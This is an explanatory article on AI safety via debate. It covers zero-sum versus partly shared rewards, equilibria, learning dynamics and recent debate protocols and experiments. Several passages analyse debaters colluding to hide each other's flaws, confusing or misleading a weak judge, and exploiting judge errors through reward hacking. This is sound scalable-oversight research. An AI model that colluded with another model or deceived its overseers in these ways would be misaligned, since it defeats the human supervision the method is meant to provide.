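# AI safety debate with more than two agents or without zero-sum rewards

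## The two-player zero-sum debate game

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers their supervisors cannot check unaided. Two AI systems debate before a weaker judge, whose verdict sets their rewards. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Their design is zero-sum, so whatever one debater wins, the other loses. Other researchers have since questioned most of that design. Some want the debaters to share part of their reward, some want more debaters or judges, and some doubt that two copies of one model can be real opponents.

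### A judge who cannot check the answer

A common way to train a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank the model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. This works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one, which they often can even for tasks they could not perform themselves, such as steering a robot through a backflip. But an answer may also contain a flaw too subtle for its reader to notice. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) points out that in such cases RLHF trains models to sound truthful whether or not they are. Researchers call the search for ways around this problem scalable oversight.

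One remedy is to have a second AI system point out flaws in the first one's answer. Criticisms can have flaws too, and the supervisor may be no better at judging them, so the two systems take turns replying to each other. Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with the board game Go. A novice can't judge a single move by a superhuman Go program, but can ask another copy of the program for the best countermove, then for the best answer to that, and so on until the game ends and the novice can count the points to see who won. OpenAI's plain-language announcement of the method, *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses.

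### The rules, and a debate about a holiday

The basic game for answering questions has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. Each debater aims to maximise its own probability of winning, so the rewards are opposed.

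Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge to pick the debater "who said the most useful true thing" as the winner. The rules don't require either debater to defend a falsehood. Unlike in a courtroom or a school debating contest, both can argue for the true answer and compete over who supports it better. After training, the developer can skip the argument and take the answer from step 2, since the later steps exist to shape what a debater says there.

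Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali is warmer, and a judge who stopped here would choose it. Alice then says that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for a trip to Bali, which makes Alaska the better choice. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater no longer expects further statements to change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge's confidence is a poor guide to when to stop, because the judge may have felt sure of Bali before the passport came up, and sure of Alaska before hearing about the expedited service.

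The debaters left out many points, including that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasant in summer, and that Hawaii is both warm and inside the United States. The full case for any answer is a tree in which each claim branches into every possible objection, and each objection branches into every possible reply. Nobody could read the whole tree. A debate follows one path from the root to a leaf, and the judge sees only that path.

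The path is evidence about the rest of the tree because at each fork the debater whose turn it was, trying to win, picked the branch most damaging to the other side. If Bali had a worse flaw than the passport, Alice would have named it, so once Bob has dealt with the passport, the judge can treat the unstated objections as no stronger. The same reasoning covers destinations that nobody mentioned. If the judge can compare any two places, Alice is safe only when she opens with the best one, since Bob would otherwise name a better place and win. She also cannot repair a bad opening by switching to Hawaii halfway through, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska and Bob should win. Irving and colleagues concede that this is unnatural among people, who learn from each other as they argue, but they are interested in debaters that already use the best arguments available.

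This inference depends on the debaters being strong enough to find the best objection and each wanting to use it. If Alice had nothing to gain from Bob's defeat, the judge could infer much less from her silence about Bali's other flaws. The inference is also harder to apply to questions that depend on many weak pieces of evidence together. Irving and colleagues suggest having one debater summarise the evidence and letting the other attack any part of the summary, but they say it is unclear whether that gives the right result in general.

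In an idealised version of the game, perfect debaters argue before a judge that is a reasonably fast (polynomial-time) algorithm. Debate can then settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest (polynomial) amount of memory. If the judge instead checks one unopposed answer, it can settle only problems in NP, a class that computer scientists believe is smaller.

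There is no such theorem for human judges, so the proposal rests on an empirical claim, which Irving and colleagues state as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Their one experiment on it used pictures of handwritten digits, with an image classifier that saw only a few pixels as the judge. Two debaters saw the whole picture, each named a digit, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% with six pixels chosen by the debaters. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. Much of the gain depended on making the liar name a digit in advance. Without that requirement, accuracy after debate was 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not misreport them, so the experiment tested selective evidence, not false statements in ordinary language.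 It also assigned one debater to be honest and the other to lie, although the rules of debate let both choose. Irving and colleagues reasoned that if an honest player beats every liar, a debater that learns to play well will learn to be honest.

### Rewards, equilibria and self-play

A game is *zero-sum* when the players' rewards add up to the same total however the game ends. In chess, for example, a win for White is a loss for Black. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a debate reward of this kind. A language model acts as judge and votes eight times on whether Alice's solution to a mathematics problem is right. If six votes favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and her critic, Bob, receives 0.25. Because the rewards add up to one, the game is strictly speaking constant-sum, but the difference does not affect how the players should play.

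In a *non-zero-sum* game, the players' total reward can vary, so they can gain or lose together. Two people carrying a piano upstairs both benefit if it arrives and both suffer if they drop it. For example, a debate becomes non-zero-sum if the designer rewards both debaters whenever the judge reaches the right answer.

To predict what debaters will learn under a given reward, researchers look for a *Nash equilibrium*: a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. If everyone drives on the right, for example, no driver gains by switching to the left. Everyone driving on the left is also an equilibrium, and the definition doesn't determine which one the players will reach. This is a problem for debate designers because a game might have one equilibrium in which the debaters inform the judge and another in which they don't. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator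 Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) therefore sets a strict test, under which a debate protocol succeeds if the answering debater gets almost all questions right in *every* equilibrium of its game. The 2018 paper expressed a similar hope, that in all equilibria both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

*Self-play* is the proposed way to get near an equilibrium. A chess program that trains against copies of itself always faces an opponent of equal strength, so each improvement makes the next game harder. Debaters can train the same way, with one model arguing both sides. OpenAI acknowledged that self-play had worked well for Go and other games without any theoretical guarantee. In debate, both debaters might become honest and lose the skill of exposing lies because they no longer encounter any, so that if one started lying again, it could win.

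### Training debaters and prompting them

Debate is a proposal for training models, but many experiments on it don't train the debaters. Instead, researchers prompt already trained models to argue for different answers, show the transcript to a judge, and count how often the judge is right. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used this method on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, with about five million calls to language models. They acknowledge that, under the theory, debate leads to accurate supervision only when the debaters have converged in training, and they offer accuracy under prompting as a proxy.

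How well prompting substitutes for zero-sum rewards depends partly on how well a prompt can make a model compete. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) prompted two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to defend opposite claims about science and technology. As a precaution, they required each copy to stick to one general line of reasoning, because developers tune such models to be truthful and the two might otherwise have drifted into making the same argument in different words. A model prompted to win receives no reward for winning, so comparing competitive and cooperative prompts shows how models respond to two instructions, which may differ from what they would learn under two systems of reward.

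Fewer researchers have trained the debaters. Arnesen and colleagues did so through self-play in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a single model both to solve mathematics problems as Alice and to criticise solutions as Bob, while keeping the weaker judge fixed. They report that the main benefit of debate emerged during training. A model trained without a critic learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its answers got worse as its reward rose. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when training included a critic. Researchers who only prompt their models cannot observe this effect.

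In machine learning, "debate" can also mean a technique in which several models discuss a problem in rounds and then vote, with the aim of producing a better answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) separates this technique from debate before a judge. The distinction matters because evidence that a group of models reasons well together doesn't show that a weaker supervisor could tell whether the group was right.

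Experiments of either kind usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues to the judge with no opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in a study with human debaters and human judges. The judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they had not read. In consultancy, one expert who had read the story argued for one of the answers, which was correct half of the time, and the judge could ask questions. In debate, two experts defended the two answers against each other. Judges were right 74% of the time after consultancy and 84% after debate.

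That gap overstates what an opponent adds if real advisers would argue for the wrong answer less than half the time. Kenton and colleagues make this point about their own 2024 results, in which debate beat consultancy on every task. They also use a stricter comparison, in which the judge answers alone. Compared with that baseline, debate clearly helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but helped little or not at all on most other tasks. Arnesen and colleagues add an intermediate case, double consultancy, in which the judge reads one-sided arguments for both answers but neither speaker sees the other's. Any advantage of debate over double consultancy must come from the debaters answering each other, since the judge reads both sides either way.

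### What a designer can change

A designer can vary the 2018 game by changing how the reward is divided, the number of debaters or judges, and whether the debaters are copies of one model. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proposes a non-zero-sum version in which debaters concede each other's correct points, although Irving and colleagues had warned that debaters rewarded together might collude. The 2018 paper sketches a game with a new pair of debaters at every step. It also suggests a majority vote of several judges to counter individual bias, and Carro and colleagues have tried panels of three to seven.

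The original plan included using copies of one model as the two debaters. If both share the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), neither is likely to be so much stronger than the other that its lies go unanswered. But identical models may also find it easier to coordinate against the judge.

These choices interact. The reward may determine whether two copies of one model compete harmlessly or cooperate dangerously, and a third debater may check the other two or ally with one of them. Evaluating each change means asking how much more accurate it makes the judge and how much it weakens the pressure that made Alice bring up the passport.

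## The case for keeping the debaters' rewards strictly opposed

In 2018, Irving and colleagues kept the debaters' rewards opposed because debate depends on each side having a reason to expose the other's mistakes. They considered rewarding honesty instead, with both debaters rewarded when both are honest, and decided that this would make the method worse. Opposed rewards also have a mathematical advantage, since two-player zero-sum games are much easier to predict and to learn than most others. The drawback is that a debater rewarded for winning learns to be convincing, which is different from learning to be right, and Irving and colleagues conceded that this sounds like training for deception.

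### Rewarding both debaters for honesty

A judge who cannot check the debaters' answers can reward them only for seeming honest, not for being honest. Irving and colleagues warn that if both debaters can earn this reward, they could collude by telling lies that sound consistent with each other, and the judge would see two experts confirming each other's account.

Suppose that, in the debate about the holiday, the only lodge in Alaska has closed and the judge's passport will arrive too late for Bali. Alice and Bob both know both facts. If each can win only at the other's expense, Alice mentions the passport, Bob mentions the lodge, and the judge learns that neither plan works. If both earn a reward when both plans look attractive, each has a reason to praise their own plan and keep quiet about the problem with the other's. The judge could then choose a plan that won't work, even if neither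 debater lies.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes a bargain between debaters as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". It gives two examples of rewards that would encourage this bargain: a bonus for both debaters when both answers seem good, and a penalty for both when the debate is inconclusive. Under either rule, the debaters' total reward depends on the judge's impression, so they can increase the total by working together to influence that impression.

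Debaters with opposed rewards still have an incentive to deceive, and experiments are needed to show how often competitive training teaches them to manipulate a judge. Irving and colleagues respond that ordinary reinforcement learning already produces systems that fool their reward functions, and there no opponent is rewarded for exposing the trick.

### Expose or stay silent

A small game shows how one change to the reward can remove the incentive to criticise. Alice and Bob have each proposed a plan with a hidden flaw. Each knows the other's flaw and decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to expose it or stay silent. If both make the same choice, the judge has no reason to prefer either plan, and each debater wins with probability 0.5. If only one exposes a flaw, that debater wins with probability 0.9. The table gives the expected rewards, with Alice's first.

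| | Bob stays silent | Bob exposes |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice stays silent** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| **Alice exposes** | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Alice gains 0.4 by exposing Bob's flaw, whatever Bob does. If he is silent, she moves from 0.5 to 0.9, and if he exposes her flaw, she moves from 0.1 to 0.5. The same is true for Bob, so exposing is a *dominant strategy*, meaning the best reply to anything the opponent does. The only equilibrium is for both to expose, so the judge hears about both flaws.

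Suppose the designer wants to encourage good proposals and gives each debater a reward of 1 whenever both plans look good at the end. This changes only the payoff for mutual silence, which rises from 0.5 to 1 each. If Bob stays silent, Alice now earns 1 by staying silent and 0.9 by exposing him. The same is true for Bob, so mutual silence is an equilibrium. Mutual exposure is still an equilibrium too, because a debater who switched to silence alone would earn 0.1 instead of 0.5. But the debaters earn twice as much when both stay silent, which leaves the judge ignorant.

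With the same numbers, the argument depends on how much the debaters trust each other. A silent debater facing an exposer gets only 0.1, so Alice does better by staying silent only if she thinks Bob will stay silent with probability above 0.8. Two strangers might not trust each other that much, but two copies of one model might.

The size of the shared reward also matters. If the reward for mutual silence were 0.8 instead of 1, a debater who alone exposed a flaw would still get more, 0.9, and exposing would remain dominant in a single debate. A designer can therefore share some reward without silencing criticism, as long as the shared amount is less than a debater can win by breaking the silence. But the designer would need to know how much a debater can win that way, which varies by question with the seriousness of the flaw and the judge's ability to understand it.

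### Flaws that are hard to explain

A penalty for inconclusive debates can suppress criticism even when the debaters are not colluding. Suppose Alice and Bob are evenly matched, and Alice notices a fatal flaw in Bob's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise her chance of winning by 5 percentage points, but there is a 10% chance that the explanation will confuse the judge. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, her expected reward for staying silent is 0.50.

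Suppose the 5 points apply only when the judge is not confused. Alice then wins 55% of those debates, which make up 90% of the total. If confusion counts as a loss for both debaters, exposing the flaw is worth 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495, slightly less than staying silent, so Alice keeps quiet. If confusion counts as a draw worth 0.5 to each, which keeps the rewards zero-sum, exposing the flaw is worth 0.495 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545, so she speaks up.

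One can also read the 5 points as Alice's overall gain, counting confused debates as draws. Exposing the flaw is then worth 0.55. Turning the draws into losses takes away 0.5 in one debate out of ten, or 0.05 on average, which leaves her indifferent. She would stay silent only if a confused judge lowered her reward by more than 0.5, for instance if both debaters then received a negative reward. So the result in this case depends on how one reads the 5 points, and slightly different numbers would reverse it.

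If the debate is a draw when the judge is confused, Alice gains by mentioning any flaw that improves her chances with a judge who understands her. If she gets no reward when the judge is confused, a 10% risk of confusion is worth taking only if mentioning the flaw improves those chances by at least about 5.6 percentage points, and a 30% risk requires about 21. Debaters will point out obvious flaws under either rule, but the second rule discourages them from raising flaws that take some explaining, which are the ones the judge most needs their help to see.

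Treating confusion as a draw gives a debater who expects to lose a reason to confuse the judge. If Bob has only a 20% chance of winning, confusing the judge raises his expected reward from 0.2 to 0.5. Irving and colleagues describe a related problem with all-or-nothing verdicts. A Go player who is behind has reason to start a large fight, because a risky move can improve the chance of winning even if it worsens the expected score. Similarly, a losing debater might search for a subtle argument that has a small chance of proving important, which would be welcome, or might lie and hope to get away with it.

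One proposal is a graded score that keeps the rewards opposed. The judge gives Alice any number from −1 to 1, and Bob receives its negative. Suppose Alice is about to lose narrowly, with a score of −0.2, and a lie would bring her 0.2 with probability 0.3 and −0.8 with probability 0.7. The lie would raise her chance of winning an all-or-nothing verdict from zero to 30%, but it would lower her expected reward under the graded score from −0.2 to −0.5.

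In Kovařík and Carey's model, debaters answer with numbers between 0 and 1 and receive zero-sum rewards. Each debater's reward is the distance between the judge's final estimate and the opponent's answer, minus the distance between that estimate and the debater's own answer. If Alice answers 0.6, Bob answers 0.2 and the judge settles on 0.7, Alice receives 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and Bob receives −0.4.

A graded score is harder for the judge to give, because it has to be a meaningful number instead of just the name of a winner. It also gives a losing debater some reason to confuse the judge, who would presumably then award zero, which is better than −0.4. Irving and colleagues propose instructing the judge to punish misleading behaviour once the opponent has revealed it, even if the debate then fails to answer the original question. When the debaters' rewards are opposed, punishing the misleading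 debater also rewards the opponent for revealing the behaviour.

### One value, whichever equilibrium the debaters reach

In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players play optimally, their expected rewards don't depend on who announces a strategy first. John von Neumann proved this result, the minimax theorem, in 1928 for games with finitely many strategies in which the players may randomise. Most other games lack this property. Suppose Alice announces her strategy first and Bob then chooses the reply that hurts her most. She does best by picking the strategy with the best worst case, which guarantees her some expected reward, v. If Bob announces first instead, she still gets exactly v. This number is the *value* of the game, and it is 0.5 in the zero-sum version of the exposing game.

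Each player therefore gets the same reward in every equilibrium. Equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable. If Alice has learned her part of one equilibrium and Bob his part of another, the two strategies still form an equilibrium, since hers guarantees her at least v and his holds her to at most v. Strategies are not interchangeable in the exposing game with a shared reward of 1. If Alice learns silence from one equilibrium and Bob learns exposure from the other, Alice earns 0.1 and would do better to change her strategy.

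Kovařík and Carey simplify their analysis of debate by using the fact that a zero-sum game has a single value. Once the question and the two answers are fixed, the argument that follows is such a game, so skilled debaters can treat it as a number when they choose their answers. The designer can then study the choice of answers separately from the arguing. If the argument had several equilibria with different rewards, the designer would first have to know which one the debaters expected.

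Zero-sum games are also easier to solve. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds an equilibrium in time that grows polynomially with the number of strategies. For games in general, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Irving and colleagues raise this difficulty for debates with more than two players, but it applies equally to two players whose rewards are not opposed.

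PPAD-hardness describes the worst case. Anyone can solve the four-cell game above by hand, with or without the shared reward, and a particular debate with shared rewards may also be easy to solve, but the designer gives up the guarantee that it will be. The polynomial-time result is also less helpful than it sounds, because a debater's strategies include every possible sequence of sentences, and no computer could list them.

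### Repeated debates

A debater might use information from earlier debates when it plays a new one. Irving and colleagues argue that this does not change optimal play when rewards are opposed, because a player can do at least as well by treating each debate as separate. A debater cannot gain from a reputation for leniency when anything that raises its opponent's reward lowers its own by the same amount.

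Shared rewards change this, even if they are too small to cause trouble in a single debate. In one version of the exposing game, mutual silence gives each debater 0.8 and exposing is still dominant. Suppose Alice and Bob play this version repeatedly, and each stays silent until the other breaks the silence, then exposes every flaw from that point on. If Alice breaks the silence, she gets 0.9 instead of 0.8 in that debate, but 0.5 instead of 0.8 in every later one. The silence therefore holds unless she values each debate less than a quarter as much as the one before it.

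The *folk theorems* of game theory generalise this example. In an endlessly repeated game between sufficiently patient players, an equilibrium can sustain any achievable combination of average rewards that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself. A huge range of outcomes meets this condition in most games, but none does in a two-player zero-sum game, because one player can get more than its guaranteed amount only if the other gets less.

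How much the folk theorems matter for debate depends on how the debaters are trained. A debater that is rewarded for only one debate and remembers nothing of the others has no later reward at stake. The theorems become relevant if debaters carry memory between debates or care about how later ones turn out.

### Learning an equilibrium

Training adjusts the debaters' behaviour after each debate rather than computing an equilibrium in advance, so the designer needs to know where these adjustments lead. Game theorists study this using *regret*, the difference between what a player would have earned over all past rounds by using the best single strategy throughout and what it actually earned. A learning method is called no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does.

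Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025) summarise the standard results in *The Hidden Game Problem*. If both players in a zero-sum game use no-regret methods, their average play converges to a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the same methods guarantee only a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a pattern of joint play in which no player would have gained by committing in advance to one fixed action. Many more patterns satisfy this weaker condition.

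In the exposing game with zero-sum rewards, every silent round adds 0.4 to a debater's regret, whatever the opponent does, so a no-regret debater must eventually expose flaws in almost every round. If the reward for mutual silence is 1, a debater with a silent opponent adds no regret by staying silent, because exposing the flaw would have earned only 0.9. Two no-regret debaters can therefore settle permanently into silence.

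In the zero-sum case, the average of each player's strategies over time converges, but the latest strategies may keep cycling, as when two rock-paper-scissors players each try to beat the other's last move. This is the same kind of instability as honest debaters forgetting how to catch lies. Irving and colleagues mention that training against a pool of opponents from different stages of training can sometimes prevent it. The first AlphaGo program used such a pool, but later versions did not.

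In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) address another difficulty, the number of possible arguments. There are 2ⁿ possible responses of n bits, and n may be in the hundreds or thousands. They assume that a debater can use an oracle, a procedure that returns the best reply to the opponent's past play. Even with a perfect oracle, the regret of any efficient method can grow with the square root of the number of possible responses, which is too large to be useful at this scale. But if the oracle adds random noise to the payoffs before picking the best reply, regret depends only on the logarithm of that number. For 1,000-bit responses, ignoring constant factors, average regret falls to 0.1 after about 70,000 debates.

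Chen and colleagues also ran small debate experiments with language models, in which adding noise improved the outcome in some settings. Their theorem assumes an oracle that finds the best available argument, and a language model may fall well short of that. Buzaglo and colleagues make the task easier by assuming that a small hidden set of responses, such as the grammatical ones, always earns more than the rest. Their method then quickly reaches a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a player who learns which action it is about to take still expects no gain from switching. This offers little protection when debaters share a reward, because mutual silence is also a correlated equilibrium.

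Some results in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* partly favour cooperation (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's model, the debaters do not know how the judge decides and have to learn it from verdicts. Each round has a new yes-or-no question. A Proposer names an answer and defends it, a Responder attacks it, and the judge says which answer the exchange supports. Nobody tells the debaters the true answer.

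One finding is that an opposed Responder should minimise its regret, which leaves out debates it could not have won, rather than its total losses. If the Proposer always gives a true answer with an unanswerable defence, the Responder loses every round. Every Responder therefore has the same worst-case total losses, even one that always agrees with the Proposer. In one example, such a Responder lets wrong answers through in at least a quarter of all rounds on average. A Responder that minimises regret limits the expected number of wrong answers to 1.5 in total. More generally, the number of wrong answers never exceeds the two debaters' combined regret.

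The result in favour of cooperation comes from a different example, with one question whose answer is unknown and an endless supply of questions whose answers the debaters already know. The judge always decides the unknown one correctly. The Proposer cannot reliably defend the known answers, because for each question it has to guess which of two arguments the judge will find conclusive. In this example, opposed debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can get half of all answers wrong, while cooperating debaters get at most one wrong.

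Those guesses alone can make the Proposer lose half of its debates. A Proposer that also made a new guess each time the unknown question came up would do no worse in the worst case, so it still counts as optimal. But an opposed Proposer that remembered the judge's earlier verdict on that question would make at most one mistake. The example therefore shows that worst-case regret is too loose a standard for opposed debaters, not that opposition forces them into error.

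The cooperating debaters in this model share the aim of giving as few wrong answers as possible. Lechner and colleagues assume this aim and conclude that training cooperative debaters is a promising and underexplored approach. But no reward within the model could instil the aim, because the true answers stay hidden. A designer who tried would have to reward answers that the judge accepts, and the 2018 objection would then apply again.

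### Recent protocols with two opposed debaters

Theorists who design debate protocols kept the two-player zero-sum form in 2025 and 2026. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the answering debater, Alice, receives a payoff between −1 and 1, and her opponent, Bob, receives its negative. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob assigns each a probability. Alice must then pick one where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Bob wins if she cannot find a mistake in his probabilities, so she cannot win with an argument so tangled that neither debater can find the flaw.

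*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the rules and strengthens the guarantee. Suppose Alice makes a claim that holds if a majority of 99 research papers correctly support it, and says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are bad. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her. If she says only 50 papers support the claim, a single bad one would overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules let Bob win outright by showing that Alice's argument is that fragile.

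The same procedure works when each paper's correctness depends on further claims. With three levels, each splitting a claim into 99 more, the bottom level has 970,299 claims. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim at every level, he reaches a false one at the bottom in about 1 of 64 debates, and he would catch a lie about 99% of the time over 300 separate debates. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is then a dominant strategy for both debaters, and that an honest Bob facing a false claim is overwhelmingly likely to succeed. The earlier protocol guaranteed only that for each dishonest strategy Alice might use, Bob had one that would beat it, and his best strategy could depend on hers in complicated ways.

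Both protocols are safe only if Bob uses the opportunities the rules give him. The proofs show that an honest Bob can beat a dishonest Alice with reasonable effort, and the opposed reward gives him a reason to do so. If Bob were also rewarded when Alice's claim survived, he could still sample the papers but might prefer not to report what he found.

### A winning answer can still be false

A zero-sum game has a single value, but that value is the debaters' expected reward and doesn't show whether the winning answer is true. Opposed rewards lead to criticism only when the judge responds well to it. Suppose the judge in the exposing game dislikes accusers, so that a lone exposer wins with probability 0.4 instead of 0.9. Silence now earns more than exposing whatever the opponent does. If the opponent is silent, silence earns 0.5 and exposing earns 0.4. If the opponent exposes, silence earns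 0.6 and exposing earns 0.5. Both debaters therefore stay silent and the judge hears about neither flaw, even though the game is still zero-sum and its value is still 0.5.

A debate can also fail with a fair judge if it is too short. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the debaters reveal true facts one at a time, up to N each. The judge updates correctly on those facts but ignores why the debaters chose them. If the answer depends on at most N facts, either debater can reveal them all, and the true answer wins. If it depends on N + 1, optimal play can produce the worst possible answer. For example, a claim might hold only if N + 1 conditions are all met. The debater defending it cannot show them all, and the other reveals unrelated facts.

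The judge might have to decide whether an odd or an even number of conditions hold. Until every condition is known, the two possibilities look equally likely, so the best answer for both debaters is a probability of one half, which is always wrong because the number is either odd or even. A designer can check for trouble by swapping the order in which the debaters speak. If their rewards change a great deal, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

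Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, analyses questions on which the truth is harder to argue for than a falsehood. Each statement for the false answer adds 1 to the judge's score for it, while each statement for the true answer adds slightly less, say 0.9. Given enough rounds, the false answer overtakes the true one even if the judge initially favoured the truth. With these numbers, a judge who starts 90% confident in the true answer favours the false one after 22 rounds.

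Suppose two debaters compete to have the judge choose their answer, and Bob hears Alice's answer before giving his own. If Alice tells the truth, Bob does better by giving the false answer and winning outright than by agreeing and sharing the prize. If Alice gives the false answer, Bob would lose by telling the truth, so he agrees. Alice foresees this and gives the false answer. The judge hears the same false answer from both, and no debate takes place.

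Sornwanee proves that this happens even if both debaters slightly prefer that the judge be right. By the same reasoning, Bob would join Alice in telling the truth if he valued a correct verdict at more than half the prize for being chosen, and Alice, expecting that, would tell the truth first. A large enough shared stake in accuracy would therefore succeed where opposed rewards alone fail, but a designer can provide that stake only on questions whose true answers are already known.

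## The case for rewards that are partly shared

A critic with a strictly opposed reward gains nothing by admitting that an answer is right. Suppose Alice solves a problem correctly, and Bob's reward is the share of the judge's votes that she doesn't win. If he agrees with her and the judge accepts the answer, he gets nothing. If he invents an objection that fools the judge 30% of the time, he gets 0.3 on average. Bob therefore attacks correct and incorrect answers alike, and the judge must work out which objections are real. Some researchers would keep the competition for cases where the debaters disagree and give them a common interest in other cases.

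### A critic who may agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a mixed-sum rule of this kind in a reply to a reader. Alice proposes a solution, and Bob agrees or disagrees. If he disagrees, the judge's verdict gives one of them a positive reward and the other a negative one. If he agrees, both are penalized if the solution is wrong and receive nothing otherwise.

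They don't specify the size of the rewards. Suppose a win is worth +1, a loss −1, and the joint penalty for a shared error is c. When Alice's solution is correct, Bob gets 0 by agreeing. If he attacks it and fools the judge with probability q, his expected reward is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, so he gains by attacking only if he can fool the judge more than half the time. The invented objection that earned him 0.3 under the opposed reward has q = 0.3, so its expected reward is now −0.4.

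Suppose the solution has a real flaw, and the judge would accept Bob's criticism with probability p. Bob's expected reward for speaking up is 2p − 1. If he agrees instead, he incurs the penalty c only if somebody discovers the error, which happens with probability d, so his expected reward is −cd. He therefore speaks up when p is above (1 − cd)/2. With a penalty of 1 and no chance of discovery, he stays quiet about any flaw that the judge would dismiss more than half the time, which includes many flaws that are hard to explain. If shared errors are discovered 40% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.3. If they are always discovered, he reports every flaw that has any chance of convincing the judge.

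Most of this rule is still zero-sum. A win and a loss add up to zero, and so do two rewards of zero, so a designer can let the critic agree without sharing any reward. Only the joint penalty changes the total. It lowers the total, whereas the shared bonus in the game of exposing flaws or staying silent raised it when both debaters stayed silent.

### Discovering a shared error

The penalty depends on d, which depends on some source of truth besides the debaters. A programming problem may come with tests that settle whether a solution works, but then the designer could reward Alice for passing them and wouldn't need Bob. For questions without such a test, the designer might have the judge review the answers the debaters agree on, or pay for an expensive investigation of a random sample.

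A judge who reviews agreed answers will also reject some correct ones, say with probability e. Bob then loses ce on average by agreeing with a correct answer, and he gains by attacking it when q is above (1 − ce)/2. With c = 1, d = 0.4 and e = 0.2, he reports a real flaw if the judge would accept it more than 30% of the time, but he also attacks a correct answer if he can fool the judge more than 40% of the time. The designer added a critic because the judge was bad at telling right from wrong alone, but the penalty helps to the extent that the judge can do so.

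An experiment that Elasky and Nakasako published in February 2026 suggests how bad a judge can be. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini played two debaters, each of whom wrote its own solution to a programming task, and the smaller GPT-5-nano could judge either, both or neither of them correct. When both solutions were wrong, the judge's verdicts were right 62% of the time if the two argued separately, but only 11% if they debated. The judge apparently saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that at least one must be right. It faced two rival solutions instead of one agreed solution, so the figures are only a rough guide to d. Across all 16 combinations of task, model and format, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 and better in one. The team later abandoned the two-proposer design because debaters have no incentive to engage with each other when the judge scores each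 only on its own answer.

Random investigations are more promising if there is an expensive but reliable way to check answers. If the designer investigates 5% of agreed answers and sets the penalty at 20, cd equals 1, which is enough for Bob to report every flaw he sees. But such a large, rare penalty would make the rewards noisy, so a debater would need many debates to learn from them.

The rule can also reward Alice more for a flawed solution than for a correct one. She earns nothing for a correct solution if Bob agrees with it. Suppose she instead submits a solution with a flaw that the judge would recognise 40% of the time, with c = 1 and d = 0.4. Bob attacks it, because he expects −0.2 from attacking and −0.4 from agreeing. Alice then wins 60% of the time and expects +0.2. She also gains from any other flaw whose probability p of being recognised is between Bob's threshold and one half,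 and raising the penalty widens this range. The designer could reward Alice when Bob agrees, but that would also reward her for errors he misses. If Bob received part of that reward, he would have a reason to overlook errors deliberately.

### What happens when the critic is free to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal prompted existing models and did not train any with the mixed-sum rule. Their experiment therefore shows how much a critic that can agree helps a judge, but not how training with this rule would change a model's behavior.

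In each debate, one copy of a strong model wrote a solution. A second copy reasoned about it and said whether it agreed, and the two then exchanged rebuttals. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were competitive programming problems, olympiad-style mathematics and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. For comparison, the judge also saw some solutions with no argument and others with only the first copy's defence. The second setup is a form of consultancy in which the consultant chooses its own answer.

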